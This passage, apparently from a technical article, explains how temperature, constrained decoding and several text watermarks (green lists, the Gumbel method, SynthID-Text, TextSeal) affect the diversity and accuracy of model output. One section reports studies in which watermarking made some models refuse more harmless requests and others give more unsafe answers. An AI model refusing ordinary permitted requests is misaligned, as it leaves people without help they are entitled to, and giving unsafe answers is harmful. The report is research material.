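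Newer experiments mostly support this finding, which rests on only one prompt and one old model. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, ran 99 sessions in which GPT-4o proposed ten fitness products each. They classified every idea by health goal, psychological need and type of product, then counted the different combinations. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the count from 89 to 97, while an equal number of ideas from people covered 209 combinations. At a temperature of 2, much of the output was too garbled to classify.

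Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. When each session got the profile of an ordinary person and had to draft and revise short titles before writing out its ideas, the count rose to 264. The model could evidently produce a wide range of ideas, but flattening the next-token distribution was a poor way to get them. Temperature affects the choice of words, and many different wordings can describe the same idea, such as a smartwatch.

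In *Recipes for Creativity*, Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand (2026) had a model invent recipes for a baking contest at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Four models, including the one that wrote the recipes, scored the results. Originality was lower at 0.5, and the higher temperatures brought no significant gain on any scale. The design may have hidden some gain, because an earlier scoring step picked the best recipe from each run under the contest's rules and could have discarded unusual ones.

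Results for other tasks vary with the model. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) collected 500 responses per model at each of the same three temperatures, where the model allowed them, and found that novelty rose in some model families and fell in others. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tried 20 combinations of temperature and top-p. Top-p had no consistent effect, and temperature mattered appreciably only for a version of the open model OLMo trained on example answers but not yet preference-tuned. That version's self-similarity score fell from 99.2 at T = 0.2 to 76.9 at T = 1.

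The clearest exception comes from chemistry. In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026), the diversity of the molecules that LLaMA3-8B proposed rose almost steadily from T = 0.25 to T = 1.5. Validity did not fall up to T = 1, though at higher settings the molecules met the stated requirements less often. Raising the temperature may work better for molecules than for stories because a different string of symbols often describes a different substance, whereas a story can keep its plot even when most of its words change.

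Lowering the temperature reliably makes answers more alike, but raising it above 1 usually adds little variety of meaning. It also damages coherence unless a strict cut-off excludes the least likely tokens.

### Forced formats

When a model fills in a form or writes a data file, its output has to follow a grammar, a set of rules for which sequences are valid. A program can enforce the grammar with a mask, which sets the probability of every token that would break the rules to zero before each draw and rescales the others. The result is always valid, but the distribution over valid answers can be badly wrong.

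For example, a model might name a drink in two tokens for a form that accepts only juices. It begins with "mango" 80% of the time and "papaya" 20% of the time. After "mango", it writes "lassi" 90% of the time and "juice" 10% of the time. After "papaya", it writes "juice" 90% of the time and "shake" 10% of the time.

| | No constraint | Choosing among valid whole answers | Token mask |
|---|---|---|---|
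| mango lassi | 72% | – | – |
| mango juice | 8% | 31% | 80% |
| papaya juice | 18% | 69% | 20% |
| papaya shake | 2% | – | – |

The second column shows the results if the program let the model write freely and discarded every drink that wasn't a juice. Papaya juice would be more than twice as common as mango juice. The mask makes mango juice more common instead, because both fruits are valid at the first step and mango keeps its 80%. The program rules out "lassi" only at the second step, after the model has chosen the fruit, so it can only add "juice".

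In general, let $\alpha_i$ be the total probability of the valid tokens at step *i*. Rescaling divides by it, so an answer *x* with an original probability of $p(x)$ ends up with

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\prod_i \alpha_i}$$

Choosing among valid whole answers would divide every $p(x)$ by the same number, the total probability of all valid answers. This would keep their relative odds, which *AdapTrack* (2025) sets as the goal for constrained output. The mask instead divides the probability of each answer by a different number, which favors answers that the model had to be forced into. Mango juice has a probability of 0.08, which the mask divides by 0.1 to give 80%. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the accumulated distortion a "projection tax" and shows that it grows with every step at which the valid tokens had little probability.

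A mask can also reduce diversity directly. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a grammar for strings of five binary digits in which a string that starts with 0 may only continue with 0. That leaves 17 valid strings, 16 of which start with 1. If the model has no preference among them, each should appear one time in 17. With a mask, the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so 00000 appears half the time. The entropy falls from 4.1 bits to 3, and the chance that two answers are identical rises from 6% to 27%, even though every answer would pass a format check.

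In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed a remedy called grammar-aligned decoding, which *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) and *TreeCoder* (2025) both describe. Their method, ASAp, samples repeatedly under the grammar and uses the earlier samples to adjust the token probabilities. In the drinks example, it would lower the probability of "mango" after samples showed that the word rarely leads to a juice. Other methods keep a population of partial answers or revise complete ones. All of these methods eventually approach the correct distribution, but they take more computation than an ordinary mask, which needs only one pass.

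Most research on forced formats has instead tested whether they make answers less accurate. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) compared a strict mode for JSON, a common data format, with looser format instructions and with free answers converted in a second step. Strict formats tended to hurt reasoning but could help with classification, probably because the list of allowed answers ruled out some errors. Converting a free answer afterwards barely reduced most models' accuracy, which suggests that the harm comes from imposing the format while the model is still working out the answer.

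*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) traced some of the accuracy lost to forced formats to a mismatch between tokens and grammar. A single token may contain both a quotation mark and a comma, and a mask that allows them only as separate tokens pushes the model into sequences it would rarely write. The paper's method enforces the grammar while allowing such combined tokens. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* found that constraints matched to the target code helped a model with 2 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) more than one with 32 billion. The effect of a forced format on accuracy therefore depends on the task, the model and how well the mask fits the way the model writes.

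### Who can still change the settings

Anyone who runs an open model can set the temperature and cut-offs freely, but the providers of commercial models decide which settings users can change. When Deng and colleagues repeated their experiment in August 2026 with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, they could not set the temperature. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), a study of mental imagery, found that the interfaces for OpenAI's and Claude's reasoning models fixed the temperature at 1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro accepted other values, but its results at 0.1, 0.55 and 1 did not differ significantly. These restrictions applied when the models were tested and may differ in later releases.

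Anthropic warns that changing the sampling settings may make its watermark unreliable, but only for its six older models, up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It gives no such warning for the other 13, either because those models don't accept changed settings or because their watermarks survive them.

Sampling settings could interfere with a watermark that uses a secret key to select among candidate tokens. If a user sets top-k to 1, only the most likely token remains, so the key cannot affect which token is selected.

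## Watermarks that raise the odds of some words

One kind of watermark can work even when only the most likely token survives the cut-offs, because its key acts earlier, on the scores, and can change which token comes out on top. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the version on which many later ones build. Before each draw, the software takes four steps:

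1. It feeds the preceding token and a secret key into a hash function, a fixed calculation whose results show no visible pattern.
2. It uses the result to seed a pseudo-random generator, which puts a fraction γ of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list.
3. It adds a bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax and draws a token as usual.

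The lists change with the preceding token, so a word that is green after "the" may be red after "a". Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists from the text alone, without running the model, and count the green tokens. Text written without the key should contain a fraction γ of them, give or take some luck. If *g* of the *T* tokens are green (*T* counts tokens here and has nothing to do with temperature), the test statistic is

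$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

This is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds its expected value. For a text of 200 tokens with 130 green and γ = 0.5, it is 30/7.07, or 4.24. Kirchenbauer's team used a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000. With δ = 2, the small model OPT-1.3B produced an average of 159.5 green tokens out of 200, and the test detected 98.4% of its texts.

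### Which words move

A bonus of 2 multiplies the weight of every green token by e², or about 7.4. The table shows the effect on the four fruits, with two of them green each time.

| | No mark | Banana and papaya green | Mango and coconut green | Average over all six splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mango | 65% | 25.0% | 82.9% | 54.3% |
| banana | 20% | 56.9% | 3.5% | 24.6% |
| coconut | 10% | 3.9% | 12.8% | 13.8% |
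| papaya | 5% | 14.2% | 0.9% | 7.2% |

The hash uses only the preceding token, so everyone who types "My favorite fruit is" gets the same list, the one for "is". If banana and papaya are on that list, banana becomes the most common answer for all of these users. At a temperature of zero, it becomes the only answer, because its new score of 3.39 is higher than mango's 2.56.

Another key would favor other fruits, but the effects don't cancel out. Mango loses more when it is red than it gains when it is green, so its average probability over the six possible splits falls to 54%. A service that keeps one key uses only one of these splits, not the average. The entropy is higher than the unmarked model's 1.42 bits under three of the splits and lower under the other three, with a mean of 1.24 bits.

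How far a word falls depends on how certain the model was. Suppose that the favorite is red and all its rivals are green:

| Favorite's probability | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mark | 50% | 73% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| With the mark | 12% | 27% | 55% | 93% | 99.3% |

An even choice becomes 88 to 12, while a word at 99% drops only to 93%. The largest fall is 46 points, for a word that started at 73%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe the same pattern for perplexity. The watermark does no harm where one token is certain, because the bonus can't overcome its lead, or where all tokens are equally likely, because the green ones are as good as the red ones. Most of the harm occurs in between, where one token is more likely than the others but the bonus can overcome its lead.

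Perplexity does not measure the loss of variety, however. If many words are equally likely and half of them are green, the text reads as well as before, but the choice loses 0.47 bits of entropy. Over 20 such choices, that divides the effective number of versions by about 700.

The watermark can also displace near-certain words. In the worst case, a word's probability drops from 99% to 93%, which makes the model seven times as likely to choose another word. If the rivals' probability is half green and half red, the chance of another word still averages 2.3% over keys, compared with 1% without the watermark. In a text with 50 such words, the chance that at least one changes rises from 39% to 69%. A hard version of the method, which bans red tokens outright, would do much more damage. Kirchenbauer's team notes that "Obama" could be on the red list after "Barack".

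### Losses by task

A larger bonus makes the mark easier to detect but does more damage, so a fair comparison has to hold detection constant. In *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2024) did this with three models of about 7 billion parameters. They set each watermark so that its detector caught 75% of marked 50-token texts and wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked ones. They then rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as 0 and the unmarked model as 1.

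| Task | Example | Loss with the plain green list |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | label a review positive or negative | 10–20% |
| Multiple choice | pick the likeliest continuation of a story | 5–10% |
| Short answers | answer a question about a passage | up to 10–15% |
| Long answers | translate from English into French or German | 5–10% |

A variant that chooses its lists based on the meaning of the preceding text did worse, with some models losing at least 30% in classification.

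Classification accuracy falls because the prompts all end with the same token, such as the colon in "Answer:", so the same lists apply to every item. If "yes" is green and "no" is red, the watermark biases the model toward "yes" every time. For one model, OPT, a randomly chosen key had a 19% chance of reducing accuracy on yes/no questions to the level of guessing. The average over keys understates the risk for a service that keeps one key, because an unlucky key would bias every request with that ending.

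Multiple-choice scores held up better because the options were whole phrases or sentences, averaging 17 words in one test and 34 in the other. Options of that length contain similar shares of green tokens, so the bonus raises them all by about the same amount. For short answers, Ajith's team used greedy decoding, so the watermark changed a token only when the bonus lifted a green alternative above the model's first choice. In translation, they noticed occasional factual errors, which are easy to miss in an average score.

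### Refusals, reasoning and facts

In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested whether watermarking changes the safety and helpfulness of seven instruction-tuned models (trained to follow requests) with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The prompts included 3,819 harmful requests and 680 harmless ones that sound harmful, such as "How to kill a Python process".

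The green list's effect varied by model. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but its refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2%, so it had become more cautious in general rather than better at spotting harm. Qwen2-7B refused 7.0% fewer harmless requests and gave 1.2% more unsafe answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B also gave more unsafe answers, but their refusals of harmless requests hardly changed.

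Watermarking also affected larger models. Qwen2.5-14B became more cautious, while Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B gave more unsafe answers. Truthfulness fell substantially in Mistral-Small-24B but stayed close to its level without the watermark in the other two. All of these models are small compared with current commercial ones, and the effects varied too much between them to predict what a much larger model would do.

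Verma and colleagues attribute the changes to the lists ignoring meaning. A word that a refusal needs, such as "dangerous", may be red while a word that leads into a harmful answer is green. They suggest that the direction of the change differs between models because the models' refusals depend on different words. The key determines which words are green, so the direction for a given model may also depend on the key.

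Worse fluency doesn't seem to be the cause. When Verma's team generated several marked answers and kept the one with the lowest perplexity, Llama's reward-model scores did not improve. Keeping the answer with the highest reward worked much better. Choosing between two answers recovered most of the loss, and with four, every model was at least as truthful as it was without the watermark. Detection hardly changed. The detector missed 6.5% of Llama's marked texts without this selection and 6.4% with two candidates, while its miss rate for Qwen2.5-14B rose from 6.1% to 7.6%.

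The mathematics behind this remedy is simple. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the mark lowers their mean by ε, the best of *n* marked answers beats a single unmarked answer by

$$\Delta_n = \sigma m_n - \varepsilon$$

on average, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws and 1.03 for four, and it grows ever more slowly after that. But an unmarked model would gain just as much from the same selection, so the gap of ε would remain if both models got four attempts. The remedy makes up for the damage with extra computation and doesn't make the watermark itself any less harmful.

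Selection may also reduce variety. Verma's team measured this with what amounts to distinct-1, pooled across answers to many prompts. With two candidates, the score rose from 0.1025 to 0.1056 for Llama and fell from 0.1230 to 0.1184 for Phi-3-Mini. They conclude that users lose no diversity, but a pooled score doesn't measure whether people who enter the same prompt get more similar answers. They accept that selection narrows the range of candidates for a single prompt.

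Watermarks can also do damage that benchmark accuracy doesn't show. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) tested prominent watermarks on medical questions and found that accuracy stayed within the margin of error of the unmarked baseline for most models and methods, but the reasoning a clinician would read got worse. Perplexity rose steadily with the strength of the watermark, but it did not predict which models would lose accuracy or reason less well.

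*Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests for factual errors more directly. It gave models a source text containing the answer to a question and compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers under the same settings. All six watermarks tested, including the plain green list, caused a net loss of accuracy, which generally grew as detection improved. With the green list, accuracy fell most for numbers and dates. A readability score would not reveal such errors, because a wrong date can be as fluent as the right one.

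### Marking only some positions

SWEET, a 2023 method designed for computer code, leaves the vulnerable words unmarked by applying the green list only where the entropy exceeds a threshold. The detector has to run the model again to find those positions. A related method, EWD, marks every token but gives low-entropy tokens less weight in the test, so a smaller bonus can be enough for detection.

In *SpARK*, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) instead use grammar to choose which tokens to mark. One version marks only the token after a verb, and others do the same for nouns or for determiners such as "the". The detector can find these positions by analyzing the text, without the language model. The table gives the loss in ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, when each method caught at least 99% of marked texts.

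| Method | Llama 2 7B, long answers | Llama 2 7B, summaries | Phi-3, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green list | 33% | 43% | 33% |
| SWEET | 13% | 23% | 30% |
| EWD | 16% | 23% | 26% |
| SpARK, after verbs | 13% | 11% | 11% |
| SpARK, after nouns | 14% | 22% | 22% |
| SpARK, after determiners | 11% | 11% | 11% |

These losses are larger than those in Ajith's translation test, probably in part because the detection target was much stricter. SpARK did best on summaries, but on Llama's long answers SWEET came close to it. At the chosen positions, SpARK bans all red tokens, and the grammatical versions put only 5% of the vocabulary on the green list. If a sentence needs a particular name after "the", that name will be on the list about one time in 20. The comparison doesn't capture this risk, because overlap with a reference would barely change if a single name were wrong.

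Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MorphMark*, vary the strength of the mark rather than its position. If the green tokens have a total probability of $P_G$, their method raises it to

$$P_G' = P_G + r(1 - P_G)$$

where the strength *r* is almost zero when $P_G$ is below a threshold and increases with $P_G$ above it. A red word at 99% leaves only 1% for the green list, so the method barely touches it. For an even choice with *r* = 0.5, the odds become 75 to 25 instead of 88 to 12. The detector needs only the key and the text.

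On three OPT models, MorphMark's best versions raised perplexity 26% to 43% less than the plain green list did. For the largest model, perplexity was 9.01 without a watermark, 9.96 with the plain list, 10.06 with SWEET and 9.66 with MorphMark. All three methods detected at least 99% of marked texts. MorphMark's gain is modest and, given the medical results, is weak evidence about reasoning or factual accuracy.

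A third approach, from *Learning to Watermark* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2025), trains a small neural network to choose the positions. The network receives a summary of the preceding text's meaning, the entropy of the next token and the share of tokens already marked. Its training rewards both a high *z* and closeness in meaning to the unmarked text. Across several models, the text marked this way had the lowest perplexity of the methods compared, without a loss of detection.

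Marking text less can make the watermark harder to detect. In tests with 1,000 image questions, *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) found that adjusting the watermark's strength by entropy alone gave the best automatic quality scores. But the detector ranked a marked text above an unmarked one only about 91% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

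Protecting the right words may not be enough either, because every marked word becomes part of the context for the words after it. Ye and colleagues switched the mark off whenever the next token was a fact. The model's attention to the relevant part of the source still fell as the mark on earlier words got stronger, and it fell further when the question came later in the answer. In their illustration, the mark changes "meeting" to "session", a harmless change, but the model then writes May 21 instead of May 12. Attention is only an indirect sign of what a model relies on. Still, when the team removed the mark from factual tokens and also increased attention to the source, errors fell by about 90%, and the detector still caught 90% of marked texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

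### Who uses green lists

No widely used chatbot is publicly known to use a green list. According to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), Anthropic bases Claude's watermark on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Gemini has used since 2024. Popular accounts can blur the difference between the two methods. Every's explainer calls the 2023 green-list method "similar" and describes Claude's system as favoring words that match a key, and Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, objects to a watermark of this general kind. If Claude's watermark replaces only the randomness, as Anthropic says, mango would keep its 65% probability when averaged over keys, whereas a green list with δ = 2 lowers it to 54%.

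## Watermarks that change only the source of randomness

In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls working out a watermark at OpenAI in the fall of 2022 that replaces the randomness used in sampling. As far as he knows, it was the first watermark for a language model. His colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested it, but OpenAI's leaders decided not to use it, mostly because they feared losing customers to a model without a watermark. Aaronson never published a paper about it, but Google's SynthID-Text follows the same principle.

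### Aaronson's method

Ordinary sampling uses one random number to pick a fruit. Aaronson's method gives every fruit its own number:

1. For each candidate token, the software feeds the last few tokens, the secret key and the candidate itself into a fixed calculation. The result is a number *R* between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key.
2. It raises each candidate's number to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that candidate.
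3. It writes the candidate with the highest result.

Suppose the key produces these numbers after "My favorite fruit is":

| | Probability *p* | Number *R* | $R^{1/p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| mango | 65% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| banana | 20% | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| coconut | 10% | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| papaya | 5% | 0.95 | 0.36 |

Banana wins. Papaya has a higher number, but that number is raised to the 20th power because papaya's probability is low. Papaya would have won with 0.98, which comes to 0.67 after being raised to that power.

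*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) restates the proof that each fruit wins with exactly its own probability. Picking the highest $R^{1/p}$ is the same as picking the lowest $-\ln(R)/p$. If *R* is uniformly random, this value behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate *p*. When several such events are due, the chance that a given one comes first is its rate divided by the total rate. The rates here are the fruits' probabilities, which add up to 1, so mango comes first 65% of the time. Specialists call this the Gumbel method because adding noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability picks the same winner.

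To check a text, a detector recomputes *R* for each token from the key and the preceding tokens, without needing the prompt or the model. Tokens in a watermarked text tend to have high values of *R*, so the detector adds up $-\ln(1-R)$, which averages 1 per token in unmarked text. For a marked token that had a probability of 1/*n*, the average is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. This is 1.5 for a token with a probability of 50% and about 2.3 for one at 20%. For a token that was certain, the average is 1, the same as in unmarked text, so this method, like a green list, leaves no trace there.

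### The tournament in SynthID-Text

Given the same key, preceding tokens and probabilities, the Gumbel method always picks the same word. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe a method that keeps some ordinary randomness. In its simplest form, with a single round, SynthID-Text works like this:

1. A calculation based on the key and the last four tokens gives every token in the vocabulary a value *g* of 1 or 0, each with even odds. I.e., it favors about half the tokens.
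2. The software draws two candidates at random from the model's next-token distribution. They may be the same token.
3. If the key favors only one of them, that one wins. Otherwise the software picks between them at random.

The effect on each fruit follows from the total probability of the favored ones, $G = \sum_y p(y)g(y)$. A favored fruit always beats an unfavored one and wins half its contests with favored ones. Since it can come up as either candidate, its overall chance is $2p(x)[(1-G) + G/2]$, or $p(x)(2-G)$. An unfavored fruit can win only against another unfavored one, and then only half the time, so its chance is $p(x)(1-G)$. One formula covers both cases:

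$$p'(x) = p(x)\Big(1 + g(x) - \sum_y p(y)\,g(y)\Big)$$

If the key favors papaya alone, papaya's probability rises from 5% to 9.75%. If it favors every fruit except papaya, the probability falls to 0.25%. Across the 16 ways to favor or not favor the four fruits, papaya's probability averages exactly 5%, because $g(x)$ and $G$ both average one half.

A single round leaves a weak mark. The two candidates are the same fruit 47.5% of the time, in which case the key has no influence. About 63% of the fruits in marked text would be favored, compared with 50% in unmarked text. SynthID-Text therefore normally runs 30 rounds, each with its own values of *g*. In principle, this is a knockout tournament with about a billion candidates, but the software can get the same result by applying the formula 30 times, each time to the probabilities from the previous round. According to *Let's Build Intuition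 for Watermarking*, tests on texts of 100 tokens detected only 4% of marked texts with one round and 88% with 28.

More rounds also push the probabilities further from where they started. Two rounds in a row that favor only papaya raise it to 18.5%, and five raise it to 80.6%. Such runs are rare, and papaya still averages 5% over all keys. (SynthID-Text also has a setting with more than two candidates per match, which is easier to detect but does change the average probabilities. Gemini does not use it.)

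The tournament runs after the software applies any temperature or cut-off. Dathathri and colleagues say it works at any temperature above zero and any top-k of at least 2, although the mark weakens as these settings remove choices.

### Three meanings of "non-distortionary"

Researchers call such watermarks non-distortionary or distortion-free, but Dathathri and colleagues found that the literature used these words for several properties, which they rank from weakest to strongest. In the formulas, *s* is a prompt, *y* is a complete answer, *k* is the key, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average.

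- One token: averaged over the random seed *r* for a single draw, every token *x* keeps its probability.

$$\mathbb{E}_r[P(x \mid r)] = p(x)$$

- One answer: averaged over keys, every complete answer keeps its probability.

$$\mathbb{E}_k[P_k(y \mid s)] = p(y \mid s)$$

- Many answers: averaged over keys, every series of *K* answers is as likely as if the model had written each one independently.

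$$\mathbb{E}_k[P_k(y_1,\dots,y_K \mid s_1,\dots,s_K)] = \prod_{i=1}^{K} p(y_i \mid s_i)$$

The Gumbel method and the two-candidate tournament both preserve the probabilities of single tokens, but not necessarily those of a whole answer, because the same preceding words can occur twice in it. If five friends in a story each say "My favorite fruit is", and the model's probabilities are the same each time, then without a watermark all five name the same fruit in 11.6% of such stories. With the Gumbel method they always do, because the key and the last four words produce the same numbers every time, although each friend taken alone still names mango with a probability of 65%.

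In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues wrote that Aaronson's method systematically biases a model's output, and they gave prompts for which the bias was easy to see. Aaronson insists that there is no inherent trade-off with quality. They may disagree because a method can preserve the odds of each word and still bias longer texts, for instance by sending the model into a loop.

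SynthID-Text prevents this with repeated context masking. The software keeps a list of the four-token sequences it has already used for the watermark, and when one comes up again, it samples the next token without the watermark. If it clears the list after each answer, every answer has the same probability as it would without the watermark. If it keeps the list for the last *K* answers, the guarantee extends to *K* answers in a row. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used *K* = 1, because remembering more answers makes the watermark harder to detect and takes more computation. If a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users never cleared the list, common phrases would soon all be on it, and only rare ones could still carry the watermark.

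### The argument that the mark is free

Aaronson and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both argue that a watermark of this kind costs users nothing. Put together, their argument has four premises:

1. A model's answer is already a random draw from a huge number of possible answers, so there is no original text for the watermark to damage.
2. The draw ordinarily uses pseudo-random numbers, and the watermark only substitutes others.
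3. Averaged over keys, every answer is as likely as before.
4. If every answer is as likely as before, users are as well off as before.

The first premise holds whenever the temperature is above zero. Mowshowitz accepts that a watermark would have to make a fully predictable model at least slightly worse. Aaronson adds that the possible answers are nearly all about equally good, but the argument doesn't depend on this, because the watermark doesn't make bad answers more likely on average.

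The second premise is true but incomplete, because a service normally starts each answer from a new seed, whereas a watermark key has to stay the same long enough for a detector to use it. Anthropic compares its watermark to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a random digit, instead of rolling a die. Two such games would almost certainly use different digits. But Anthropic also says that the key and the few preceding words determine Claude's choice. A closer analogy would be a game in which the last few moves determine where in pi to look, so that two games with the same recent moves would get the same next digit.

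The third premise is correct for one answer if the software masks repeated contexts. The fourth then follows for anyone who needs only one answer, because the average rating in the earlier formula depends only on each answer's probability. It does not follow for people who compare several answers, or for a million people who each ask once, because their answers can be copies of one another even when each has the right probability.

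### How often two people get the same fruit

Suppose two people send the same prompt to a service that keeps one key, and the model is about to name a fruit. Without a watermark, the two draws are independent, so the chance of a match is the sum of the squared probabilities:

$$S = 0.65^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.475$$

With a one-round tournament, both people face the same favored fruits, although the software draws their candidates separately. For a given key, the chance of a match is $\sum p'(x)^2$. The factor $1 + g(x) - G$ averages 1, so its square averages 1 plus its variance. Each *g* has a variance of ¼, and working this through gives the average over keys:

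$$\mathbb{E}\sum_x p'(x)^2 = S + \tfrac14\Big(S + S^2 - 2\sum_x p(x)^3\Big)$$

The sum of the cubes is 0.284, so the second term adds 0.033 and the chance of a match becomes 50.8%. The added term is zero if one token is certain and positive otherwise, so each further round raises the average chance of a match as long as there is any choice left.

For four options, the formula implies that each round raises the chance of a match by at least one twelfth of the square of the remaining chance of a difference. After 30 rounds, the chance that both people get the same fruit is at least 77%. For an even choice between two words, which would match half the time without a watermark, the chance of a match is at least 89%. The last column of the table shows the chance that two answers agree on five choices in a row, if all five are as open as the fruit question.

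| | One choice | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 47.5% | 2.4% |
| Tournament, one round | 50.8% | 3.4% |
| Tournament, 30 rounds | at least 77% | at least 27% |
| Gumbel method | 100% | 100% |

With the Gumbel method, the two answers are identical. Both start with the same word, so the second word is chosen after the same preceding text and is also the same, and so on to the end. Everyone who sends that prompt gets the same text, as if the service restarted its random number generator from the same seed at every request.

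With the tournament, the answers eventually diverge, and from then on most of their four-token sequences differ. But the key can still affect answers in the same way wherever they share a phrase, even if they respond to different prompts. After "is one of the most", for example, one key would favor the same adjectives for every user. Chat software also usually inserts the same few markers between a prompt and the answer. If those markers fill the four-token window, the key favors the same opening words in every conversation.

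### Ways to restore some variety

A watermark does not have to make answers alike. Kuditipudi and colleagues recognized in 2023 that a user who repeated a prompt would get the same response, so their software reads its random numbers from a long secret sequence, starting at a random position for each answer, instead of computing them from the preceding words. This is much closer to Anthropic's Monopoly game. With 256 possible starting positions, the chance that two people get the same fruit would be 47.7%, almost the same as without a watermark. The team reports that any remaining connection between answers was not noticeable in practice. The drawback is slower detection, because the detector has to try every starting position.

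Aaronson credits Christ, Gunn and Zamir with a version of his scheme that achieves cryptographic indistinguishability. If nobody without the key can tell marked output from unmarked output, however many answers they collect, users can't observe any loss of variety.

*TextSeal*, from Meta, uses two keys. Before each token, the software picks one at random, choosing the second with probability α, and applies the Gumbel method. Two requests use the same key with probability $(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2$, in which case they always match. Otherwise, they match as often as two ordinary draws. At the default α of 0.1, the chance that two requests get the same fruit is still 90.6%. At 0.5, it falls to 73.8%. However many people send the prompt, they will get at most two different fruits, one for each key.

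Splitting evenly between the keys doubles the amount of text needed to detect the watermark with the same confidence as a single key. At α = 0.1, the test statistic keeps about 90% of its strength. Sander and colleagues also tried switching the watermark off at some tokens, and one version balanced detection and variety about as well as using two keys. They chose two keys partly because the method works well with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one propose the next few tokens.

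### Measured losses of variety

Dathathri and colleagues state that the version of SynthID-Text they tested involves "some reduction to inter-response diversity". They don't quantify this reduction in their main text, but they report that, for the same loss of diversity, their watermark was easier to detect than the Gumbel method.

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues at ETH Zürich ran the most direct test in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026). They had Llama 3.1 8B answer each of 100 questions 100 times, with 200 tokens per answer, and used self-BLEU to measure the overlap between answers to the same question. With each watermark set to a strength at which the detector caught 95% of marked texts and wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked ones, the watermarks with the highest quality generally had the lowest diversity. The Gumbel method was among those with the highest quality and the most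 similar answers.

Gloaguen and colleagues explain this with a framework in which each watermark is as strong as possible within some limit on how far it may change the model's distribution. A green list limits the change under every key, so banana may become more likely and mango less likely, but all four fruits remain possible. The Gumbel method limits only the average change over keys, so the key can completely determine each draw. Gloaguen and colleagues prove that if the average is the only limit, and the key's scores can take any value in a continuous range, the strongest watermark always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A watermark that is easy to detect and changes the distribution little on average therefore tends to reduce variety between answers.

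The exact trade-off is tentative because the study measured quality by perplexity, which can miss wrong facts and poor reasoning, and tested diversity on only one fairly small model. In a separate test on two coding benchmarks and one mathematics benchmark, the watermarks that limit only the average also kept more of the model's accuracy at the same strength of detection.

Sander and colleagues compared their own method, *TextSeal*, with SynthID-Text on a larger model, Qwen 3.5 27B, using 2 to 20 tournament rounds. TextSeal was easier to detect at every level of diversity they tested. They acknowledge that it "trades diversity, not quality, for detectability", which could matter to people who brainstorm or pick the best of many answers. They also suggest that the extra loss of diversity may be small for current reasoning models, whose training has already left them with few choices, but they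 did not measure this across model families.

The watermark hardly changed average accuracy in their tests. Over 12 benchmarks, accuracy at a temperature of 0.6 was 70.6% both with and without the watermark. At a temperature of 1.0, it was 69.1% with the watermark and 69.3% without it. The largest consistent drop was on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, where accuracy fell by 3.7 points at both temperatures. In every task the model failed only with the watermark, it wrote the function but left out an import line the code needed.

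Sander's team reran some of the benchmarks with other seeds and keys, and concluded that the differences were within the normal variation. That is reassuring about the method in general, but less so about a service that keeps one key. If that key makes the import line at the start of a program less likely, many users could get programs without it, even though another key would have made the line more likely. The team didn't test whether this caused the drop.

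### What people noticed

Google tested SynthID-Text on Gemini users. It randomly sent some requests to a model with the watermark and an equal number to the same model without it, then compared how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01 points higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

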